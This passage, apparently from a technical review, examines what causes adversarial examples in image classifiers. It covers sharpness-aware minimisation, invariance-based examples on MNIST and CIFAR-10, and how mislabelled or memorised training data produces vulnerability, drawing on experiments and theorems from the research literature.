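Zhang and colleagues interpret SAM as teaching networks to rely on robust features. They support this with a simple linear model that has one robust feature and many weak ones, each with an average value of η in the direction of the label. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε). SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε limits the change to the weights instead of the input. For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. The model matches the direction of the proposed effect, but the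 effect is tiny unless SAM perturbs the weights by a large amount.

Crawford and colleagues tested the robust-feature interpretation by measuring how large a perturbation must be to alter the features that networks share. They computed attack directions from the four-network ensemble and recorded the smallest perturbation that fooled the fifth network. On CIFAR-10 this perturbation had an average ℓ2 size of 0.38 after ordinary training, 0.38 after SAM and 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN the figures were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. By this measure SAM did not make the shared features more robust.

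SAM reduced the number of low-scoring examples. Multiplying each reported share by the network's error rate under attack gives a rough division of all test images. This estimate treats the few images the network misclassified even before the attack like the rest.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Still correct | Fooled, score below 0.10 | Fooled, score 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | Ordinary | 66.5% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
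| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | SAM | 79.1% | 5.8% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | Ordinary | 3.7% | 38.1% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | SAM | 7.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | Ordinary | 47.7% | 18.1% | 34.2% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | SAM | 64.0% | 0.1% | 35.9% |

On SVHN, SAM removed nearly all the low-scoring examples and left the number of high-scoring ones almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10 at 3/255, it more than halved the number of low-scoring examples, but robust accuracy rose by only about four points because most of those images were now vulnerable to high-scoring attacks. Two weaknesses that need different perturbation sizes would produce this pattern.

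The pattern also explains Zhang and colleagues' results, because their perturbation budgets were small enough that SAM can raise robust accuracy without making any feature more robust. Their ℓ2 tests used a budget of 32/255, or about 0.125, which is a third of the average perturbation needed to alter shared features. Their ℓ∞ tests used 1/255, a budget at which Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks were low-scoring.

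### Whether a low score marks a separate cause

A low score could also occur when the networks share a non-robust feature. Suppose five networks all use the same one, but the attacked network's decision boundary happens to lie slightly closer to the image. A perturbation that only just crosses this boundary will not reach the other four boundaries, even though it changes a real feature of the data.

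*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured gaps of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Images moved in an adversarial direction reached the attacked network's boundary after an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64, and the average gap between this boundary and a second network's was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum needed to fool the attacked network would therefore typically fool both networks, while the minimum itself would often fool only the attacked one.

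When an attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, its failure to transfer can be weak evidence that two networks use different features. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran two such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The resulting examples did not transfer even to a copy of the same network saved at epoch 80, though the network is unlikely to have replaced most of its features in the last 20 epochs. Crawford and colleagues' PGD attack does not stop at the decision boundary, but at 1/255 it fails on most images, and many of its successes probably only just cross the boundary.

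The cut-off of 0.10 gives some protection against this problem. If the other four networks were just short of their own boundaries, their probabilities for "dog" should already be well above 6%. This protection is weaker if a network's prediction changes abruptly near the boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed PGD in steps of 2/255 and found that a ResNet-18 soon became confident in the wrong answer after a brief stage of uncertainty. If the change is that abrupt, the other networks' probabilities could barely move even when the networks are close to their boundaries.

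The same study weakens the evidence from sharp minima. Walter and colleagues measured sharpness in the last layer's weights, using a formula that contains the factor Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability given to class j. With two classes, this factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. Sharpness therefore peaked at the decision boundary and fell almost to zero beyond it. Crawford and colleagues may have found sharp minima only because their examples had barely crossed the boundary, although they plotted the loss over changes to the image rather than to the weights. Comparing low-scoring and high-scoring examples that the network classifies with equal confidence would help to test this explanation.

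Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that a last-layer measure of this kind can grow without limit while every prediction stays the same, so it is unreliable for comparing networks. Walter and colleagues' peak is more reliable because attacking a single network does not change its weights.

Networks may also share a feature but give it different weight. Ilyas and colleagues expected transfer only between networks that use non-robust features "in a similar manner". Waseda and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-18s that had the same starting weights. They perturbed images to make one network predict one random class and the other network predict another, which worked on more than 90% of images. New ResNet-18s trained on these images reached 50.1% accuracy on clean test images when the training images were labelled with the first network's target classes, and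 59.2% when they were labelled with the second's. The perturbations evidently carried information about both classes, and each original network had responded more to one part of it. A feature that matters a lot to one network and very little to four others would receive a low score, even though it is a real pattern in the data.

These alternatives are less plausible for the deliberately made bugs. Crawford and colleagues made the examples for their augmentation test with a budget of 16/255, about five times the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to alter shared features. A slightly closer boundary in one network cannot easily explain why so large a perturbation fools only that network. New networks also learned almost nothing from non-transferring examples with random targets. Together with Nakkiran's results, these findings are good evidence that bugs exist.

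The score is weaker evidence that 64.3% of successful attacks at a perturbation size of 1/255 are bugs. It classifies an attack as a bug if the attack fails to affect other networks, so it cannot show that these examples carry no class information. The SAM results don't resolve this, because SAM might just make the boundaries of separately trained networks more alike. Fewer images would then be unusually close to one network's boundary, which would raise both robust accuracy and the scores.

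Two experiments on the low-scoring examples from ordinary PGD would be more direct. The first would enlarge each perturbation by 20% or 50% in the same direction and check whether the other networks then give the same wrong answer. They should if their boundaries are only slightly farther away. The second would relabel the images with the attacker's random targets and train a new network on them, using high-scoring examples of the same size as a control. If the low-scoring examples are bugs, a new network should learn much less from them than from the control set.

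## Models that react too much and models that react too little

The attacks described so far change a model's answer while the image still looks the same to a person. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer after the image has become something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that some networks still classify as a 3.

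They define both failures with a labelling oracle, O. This function gives each input the label that people would give it, or the symbol ⊥ if people would recognise no class in it. Let f be the model and x an input it classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x). A perturbed input x* within the budget ε is then

- a *sensitivity-based example* if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x);
- an *invariance-based example* if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

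Robust accuracy usually relies on the original label, so an invariance-based example counts in the model's favour.

### Why one budget cannot remove both

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class people assign to x. Pixel norms do not match human judgement. If they did, every perturbation larger than ε*(x) would change that class and every smaller one would preserve it. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible.

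Suppose a developer trains a network to give the same answer for every perturbation of this photograph up to some ℓ2 budget. If the budget is 19 or more, a network that meets this goal will call the pineapple a goldfinch. If the budget is smaller, the training does not cover the noise, and the network may change its answer even though the bird looks the same.

Human studies confirm the mismatch between pixel norms and human perception in both directions. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, note that slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image can change more than 3,000 of its 3,072 values, yet a dog still looks like a dog. They also recruited 399 people online for three labelling studies. In one, people gave the correct label only 3% of the time when about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits were changed.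 Sen, Zhu and colleagues also measured a mismatch in a behavioural study, reported in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance measure, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. With such a measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so a program could store one example of each class and label any new image without error by its nearest example.

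The argument is about a training goal and does not show that every model must fail in one of the two ways. A model that agreed with people on every image would have neither kind of example. The two aims also conflict only on images where ε*(x) is smaller than the budget. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) note that in a linear model the two failures depend on different quantities, and one can change without the other. The largest singular value of the model's matrix limits how much the output can react to a small change in the input, and the smallest limits how little it can react.

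They also describe an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can change its answer, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it is wrong whenever a change to a correctly classified input changes the true label.

### Handwritten digits that change class within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood large perturbations. Their images have 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The ℓ0 attack builds an invariance-based example without consulting any model:

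1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those training digits slightly, and keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply each combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative network to pick the candidate that looks most like a real 3.

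The last two steps discard differences that don't affect the digit's identity, such as a slightly longer stroke at the bottom. They halve the number of changed pixels on average, and successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels. The simpler ℓ∞ attack blends the original digit with an aligned digit of another class as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor.

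Forty people then labelled the modified digits, mixed with an equal number of unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Norm and budget | Automated attack | Hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated attack misses many changes that a person can make by hand. Within a budget of 0.4, a person can turn nearly nine in ten digits into another digit, so any network that keeps its original answer for every change within that budget must be wrong about most of the edited images.

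The next table compares four networks. The robust accuracy columns give accuracy on the original labels under attacks meant to change the network's answer. The agreement columns give the share of successful invariance-based examples on which the network chose the same new label as people did. In the table, PGD means adversarial training with PGD, and Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces each pixel to black or white.

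| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 (25 pixels) | Agreement, ℓ0 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues explain why reducing pixels to black or white has this effect. A dark pixel that brightens from 0 to 0.4 still counts as black, so most ℓ∞ attacks never reach the classifier. But grey strokes just below half brightness disappear too, even when a person can see that they turn a 1 into a 4.

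Every defended network, including two others that Tramèr and colleagues tested, agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The ℓ∞ figures are uncertain because few images changed label at 0.3, and the difference between 33% and 0% may come from fewer than ten images. The 0% results are also partly true by definition, since a network that keeps its answer everywhere within 0.3 must miss every change of label there.

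Networks trained with smaller budgets gave a less predictable result. After adversarial training at 0.2, a network scored only 6% against PGD at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, so its resistance did not extend beyond the training budget. Its excess invariance did extend further, making it more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples made at 0.3 and above. A likely reason is that PGD needs to find only one weak direction, while an invariance-based example tests a particular direction, towards another digit. The network can react too little in that direction and still be weak in others.

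A network with proven robustness can still miss changes that alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On 100 automated examples made at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which may no longer fit the changed images. If hand editing can turn 88% of all test digits into another digit within the 0.4 budget, then at least 75% of test digits have a guaranteed answer and can also be changed in this way.

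### Overly robust features

These networks ignore changes that matter to people, but still classify ordinary test digits well. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with *overly robust features*, patterns that predict the label in a dataset but not in the wider task, and that survive perturbations large enough to change the true label. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 uses a lot of ink, so this count helps to identify 8s in MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or white, so changing one by 0.4 rarely moves it across the threshold. The count would presumably be a poor predictor across all the ways people write digits, with thick or thin pens.

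They formalise the idea with a task in which the true class z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has three kinds of feature:

- x₁ = z/2, whose sign alone determines the label people give;
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise;
- x₃ to x_{d+2}, which are d noisy features with an average of z/√d and a spread that grows with k.

In the wider world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Collecting a dataset usually removes odd inputs, which the model represents by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

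A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore about 95% accurate on the dataset. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot reverse the sign of x₂, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also about 95%. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 reverses x₁ and the true label, so the attacker can make this classifier disagree with people on every input.

The same dataset also produces the opposite failure. Tramèr and colleagues add a few wrong labels so that x₁ no longer predicts the label perfectly, and the most accurate classifier then also gives some weight to the noisy features. Changing all the noisy features by a small amount proportional to 1/√d reverses the classifier's answer without changing the sign of x₁. The noisy features are non-robust in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues described. In this model, both failures arise because the dataset contains patterns that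 predict its labels but that people do not use.

If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can randomise it during training. Randomising x₂ and the noisy features would leave x₁ as the only useful one. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits slightly before adding the adversarial perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on invariance-based examples. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to reach, as expected if some of those perturbations change the label. But networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

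Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried a more direct remedy in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They generated 500 invariance-based examples with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them, and trained networks on the examples, using the most common answer for each as its label. They tested the networks on 100 examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

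| Training | Unmodified digits | PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training again made the network worse on invariance-based examples. Training on one kind of example and then the other undid much of the protection from the first, while training on both at once gave a better balance. The human labels were essential, because when Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's labels instead, the ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9%.

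At one point during the combined training, the network scored 87% against PGD and 76% on the hand-made examples. These scores suggest that the trade-off is looser than the word "fundamental" implies, although such a point is easy to pick out in hindsight. At a perturbation size of 0.3, hand editing changed the label of only 26% of digits, so a network could satisfy both aims on most of the others. However, no training method in the study beat the ordinary network's 80% on the hand-made examples.

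### The limit on CIFAR-10

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, accept that perturbations of 8/255 preserve the true label of CIFAR-10 images, but find that perturbations of 16/255 change some labels and those of 32/255 change many. At 16/255, perturbations made by attacking an ordinary network leave the picture recognisable, while those made by attacking an adversarially trained network can make a frog look partly like a deer.

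Standard adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to such contradictory labels, but the labels are probably only part of the reason. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the larger budget also lowered accuracy against attacks at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. Contradictory labels don't readily explain why training on larger attacks would make a network less resistant to attack, and the training itself may have gone badly.

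Even 8/255 seems to be too much for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula to their loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same however much computing power the developers use. The fitted value of E was 0.48. Across the networks studied, accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, so a loss L of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% accuracy.

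This ceiling is an extrapolation. Their best network, which set a record at the time, reached 73.7% against AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks. A second formula, which treats the quality of synthetic images differently, gave E = 0.52, or about 87% by the same conversion. The fits suggest robust accuracy will level off below 100%, but they don't determine the level precisely.

To find out why it might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled them, as did GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also interpret images. On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly. If they were also right on the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

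This is close to the predicted ceiling, though the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images, and the sample was only three colleagues who know the dataset. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unattacked versions, but they still misread more than one in ten. The attack therefore accounts for only about six of the nine and a half points that separate people from a perfect score.

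Bartoldson and colleagues avoid some of this problem with a separate count. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who was confident, gave it the original label. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images the network got wrong at 8/255 were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The other 1,902 images were valid, so most of the failures are still sensitivity-based.

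In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, both may classify an attacked image of a horse as a dog. If the image now shows a dog, the network's answer is correct under the oracle's definition and counts as an error only because the benchmark keeps the old label. To get a perfect score, a network would have to classify that image as a horse, which would make the image an invariance-based example.

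### Whether these are two phenomena

Jacobsen and colleagues argue that "adversarial example" has become a name for several limitations of models, which may come from different shortcomings in learning. One of their own constructions shows how a single shortcoming can produce both kinds of adversarial example. The task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates.

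A typical point on the inner sphere moves to the outer sphere if its length in the ten ignored coordinates increases by about 0.70. The classifier still labels it "inner", so this is an invariance-based example. A point on the outer sphere can stay there while some of its length shifts from the coordinates the classifier uses to the ones it ignores. Its length in the coordinates the classifier uses falls, and the label changes to "inner", so this is a sensitivity-based example. The two attacks start on different spheres, but both exploit the ignored coordinates and end at points on the outer sphere that the classifier labels "inner".

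Something similar happens with ordinary photographs. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes an algorithm that starts from one image and moves towards a very different one in steps that barely alter the network's confidence in the first image's class. The final picture looks almost identical to the second image, but the network still assigns it to the first image's class. The network's output has therefore stayed the same despite a complete change of content, far larger than the usual limits on perturbation size allow. The output also differs from the one for the second image because of a difference that people can hardly see. The finding fits the oversized class regions that Salvatore and colleagues propose as a cause.

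Adversarial training could also reduce one kind of error and increase the other even if both came from a single mismatch between the model's boundary and people's judgments. Suppose the boundary between 3s and 5s lies too close to the 3s. Moving it away protects the 3s from small perturbations, but if it moves too far, the model will label as 3s some images that people read as 5s.

Invariance-based examples are therefore best understood as the same kind of disagreement between model and people, except that the model keeps its answer when people change theirs. They can still arise from a different cause in training. An overly robust feature cannot explain why an ordinary network changes its answer under a perturbation of 1/255, which is too small to reverse that feature. A bug in a single network also cannot explain why several differently trained networks all classify a hand-drawn 5 as a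 3.

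## Mislabelled and memorised training data as a cause

In the model of overly robust features, a few wrong labels were enough to make the most accurate classifier give weight to fragile noise. Wrong labels can also create adversarial examples directly. A network that fits a cat photograph labelled "dog" will probably also output "dog" for images in a small region around it. Any other cat picture is then vulnerable if the attacker can move it into that region with a perturbation of the allowed size.

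Test accuracy may not reveal the problem, because these regions can be so small that natural images almost never fall inside one. Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new data. In *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) asked whether such overfitting is still benign when the model is attacked.

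### How many wrong labels it takes

Suppose a random image has probability p of falling inside a ball of radius r in image space. If a share η of labels is wrong, each training image has a chance pη of landing in the ball with a wrong label. The chance that none of m training images does so is (1 − pη)ᵐ, or about e^(−pηm). If at least one does, every point in the ball is vulnerable at a budget of 2r, because no two points in the ball are farther apart than that.

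The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues applies this reasoning to k balls at once. It assumes that

- the balls together contain at least a share c₁ of the probability;
- each ball contains at least c₂/k, where c₂ is no larger than c₁;
- all the images in any one ball belong to the same true class.

If random errors flip each label independently with probability η, and

m ≥ (k / (η·c₂)) · ln(k/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set has an error of at least c₁ under attacks with budget 2r. The proof adds up the chances of failure. Each ball lacks a wrong label with probability at most e^(−ηc₂m/k), and k times this quantity is at most δ once m reaches the stated size.

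Suppose, for example, that 1,000 separate balls each hold 0.09% of the probability, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9, and let δ be 0.05.

| | 1% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training images at which about half the balls contain a wrong label | 77,000 | 7,700 |
| Training images at which the theorem covers every ball | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
| Balls with a wrong label, given 50,000 training images | 36% | 99% |
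| Inputs this makes vulnerable | 33% | 89% |

With 1% label noise, about 500 of 50,000 training labels are wrong, and these make a third of all inputs vulnerable. The example favours the theorem, however, because it assumes that 90% of the data fit into only a thousand balls with a radius of half the perturbation budget.

### Why the theorem is weak for images

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, dropped the assumptions that each ball holds enough probability and only one class. Take any bounded region that has probability μ and that N balls of radius r can cover. If

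m ≥ (8N / (μη)) · ln(2N/δ),

every classifier that fits the data has an error of at least μ/4 at budget 2r. The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. The proof first keeps only the more common of the two classes in the region, then discards the balls that contain very little of it, which leaves at least half of that class. In the example above, the theorem needs 9.4 million training images at 1% noise or 940,000 at 10%, and guarantees an error of 22.5%.

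The theorem's weakness is the number of balls it needs to cover the images. For MNIST's 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering every possible image would require about 10^784 training examples. An exact count of the cubes gives closer to 10^548, which is also impossible. Real digits occupy a much smaller region, but even so, covering does not fully explain the results on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network's error under attack reached 80% with 10% wrong labels and a budget of 0.004, and also with 70% wrong labels and a budget of 0.001. If covering alone explained this, a fourfold larger budget would make up for having a seventh as many wrong labels. That would require the images to vary in fewer than two dimensions, which is too few for real photographs.

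No better theorem of this generality is possible. Paleka and Sanyal prove that for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples in d dimensions and remain robust almost everywhere. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. This classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves, and ordinary training is unlikely to find anything like it.

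The harm from memorising wrong labels depends on what kind of function the model learns. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. One family of classifiers gives the wrong answer only at the mislabelled points themselves. Another gives the wrong answer throughout a T-shaped region at each mislabelled point. The T's narrow stem touches the line at that point, and its wide head lies just above the line. The T barely affects accuracy on the line, but an attacker can push every point beneath the head up into it. A few wrong labels can then make a large share of the data vulnerable.

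They saw a similar shape in a small network trained on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of the labels flipped. The data hardly varied in the third dimension. Moving points 0.04 along it put almost all of them in a single class's region, while balls of radius 0.04 around the mislabelled points covered much less of the data. This resembles the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin. Both explanations could be true, since fitting wrong labels may be one reason a boundary lies so close to the sheet of natural images.

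### Black and white squares

As part of the 2019 debate, Nakkiran built a dataset in which wrong labels cause nearly all the vulnerability. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 shifted by random noise of up to 0.1. Ten percent of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier based on overall brightness withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9, because every pixel keeps its sign.

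Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without the pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and no network could give them different labels. With it, the network can tell the mislabelled images apart by their random pixel patterns. Nakkiran argues that the network first learns the correct boundary, and later has to make its output change very steeply to fit the wrong labels.

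The covering argument explains only a small part of this result. Two white images can differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, so a single mislabelled white image makes all of them vulnerable at a budget of 0.2. But the network had become fragile at a budget of about 0.01. The argument doesn't guarantee vulnerability at that budget, because with 3,072 noisy values per image, the nearest mislabelled image is almost always more than 0.18 away.

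These adversarial examples are bugs with a known origin in training. Brightness is the only pattern that predicts the label, and it is extremely robust, so no non-robust feature is involved. The bugs that Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues studied transferred poorly between networks, but bugs of this origin may not always do so, since two networks trained on the same wrong labels might develop similar weaknesses.

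### Noise that hardly affects ordinary accuracy

In linear regression, fitting noise can ruin robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies models with far more input features than training points, using the smallest weights that fit every point. When overfitting is benign, the ordinary error tends to zero as the training set grows. But if the noise is not too small, the error under adversarial perturbations of any fixed ℓ2 size grows without limit, even though the true relationship is robust.

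For example, suppose a model is trained on 1,000 points. Each point has one useful input, with a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1, and a million irrelevant inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The outputs contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each training point has an almost unique pattern across the irrelevant inputs, so the model can fit that point's error by placing weight on its pattern. A new point's pattern barely overlaps with the old ones, so the model's prediction for it is typically off by less than 0.05.

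The weights that fit the errors are each tiny, but there are a million of them. Their squared length is about nσ²/(ps²), where n is the number of training points, σ the size of the errors, p the number of irrelevant inputs and s their standard deviation. Here the squared length is 1,000, so the length is about 32. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of these weights changes the prediction by 3.2, while a move of that size could change the true output by at most 0.1.

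The effect disappears when there is no noise in the outputs. Hao and Zhang note that the fitted weights are then a projection of the true ones, so they cannot be longer, and the model is robust. When there is noise, and under further conditions on the data, every penalty on large weights either leaves the model fragile or makes its ordinary error shrink much more slowly. Hao and Zhang also prove a related result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training.

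Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extend the question to every method that fits noisy data closely. In one simulation with 80 training points, a smooth estimator that did not fit the noise had a median squared error of 0.072, which rose to 0.158 under perturbations of 0.05. An estimator that fitted every point exactly had a similar error without perturbations, 0.093, but it rose to 0.827 with them. Peng and Yang also describe a "curse of sample size", in which more data can make such estimators worse under attack because the attacker has more noisy points within reach.

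Peng and Yang conclude that a network that fits noisy data cannot have the best possible robustness, whatever its architecture. Their formula makes this much less of a concern for images, and they note that high dimension can soften the effect. With n points in d dimensions and a small budget r, the unavoidable extra error is of order n·r^d. For 50,000 points and a budget of 8/255, ignoring constants, that is about 1.5 in three dimensions, 0.05 in four and less than 10^(−25) in twenty. Like the covering theorem, the result limits the best possible model, and trained networks may do much worse.

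### Experiments with digits and photographs

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a toy dataset made from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made each of the 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one of these images, and they flipped some of the labels. With little pixel noise, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. With more noise, it began to fit them, and its error under attacks of 64/255 rose rapidly while its test error at first remained very low.

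In the network's last hidden layer, attacked 0s that the network now classified as 1 clustered around the training 0s mislabelled "1", as the theory predicts. On the full MNIST dataset, and on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, random wrong labels again raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary test error.

The toy network fitted the correct labels first and had far fewer adversarial examples before it fitted the wrong ones, which supports early stopping as a defence. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the wrong labels first when each training step used the entire dataset, so stopping early would not have kept them from learning those labels. This happened on arithmetic tasks and in a small network trained on MNIST.

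Random label flips are also a poor model of human mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips are nearly as harmful as deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which training points to mislabel. Given twice the perturbation budget and a somewhat larger training set, random flips cause at least half as much adversarial error as the best-placed ones. Human errors are less evenly spread, because people tend to mislabel unusual images with few natural neighbours.

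To measure the difference, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) in which three people had labelled each image. The majority label was wrong for about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and about 40% of CIFAR-100 images. On both datasets, networks that fitted these labels were more robust than networks that fitted labels with the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people had mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network's loss on such an image rises more when it is trained without that image.

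### Memorisation during adversarial training

If fitting wrong labels causes vulnerability, adversarial training should discourage networks from fitting them. Sanyal and colleagues found several mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary networks had fitted these labels, while networks adversarially trained with PGD or TRADES had not. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, but an adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which were mislabelled.

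This shows that an adversarially trained network fits nearly all correct labels on MNIST, but not that it fails to fit most wrong ones. Giving random labels to 15% of the full training set of 60,000 images would make about 8,100 labels wrong, so the network apparently fitted around 7,000 of them.

Networks can memorise even wrong labels robustly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Adversarial training with PGD failed to fit these labels, but TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on them, even under PGD attacks at 8/255. PGD training failed because of unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity. It also fit the labels when it began with unperturbed images and introduced the attacks gradually.

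The TRADES result limits what the covering argument can explain. If many CIFAR-10 images had a differently labelled neighbour within 8/255, no network could predict the assigned label everywhere within that distance of each image. So a wrong label does not force nearby images to be vulnerable at that budget. It can do harm only through the way a particular network fits it.

Memorisation does cause a different problem in adversarial training, called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then falls. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to training targets that assign full probability to one class, which can be unreasonable for an attacked image near a class boundary even if its original label is correct. They support this explanation by noting that robust overfitting does not occur when the perturbation budget is small, and that separately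 trained networks have difficulty with largely the same images.

Their remedy penalises the network's predictions when they move too far from its average prediction over earlier passes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against AutoAttack.

| Training | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| The same with the remedy | 50.6% | 49.6% |

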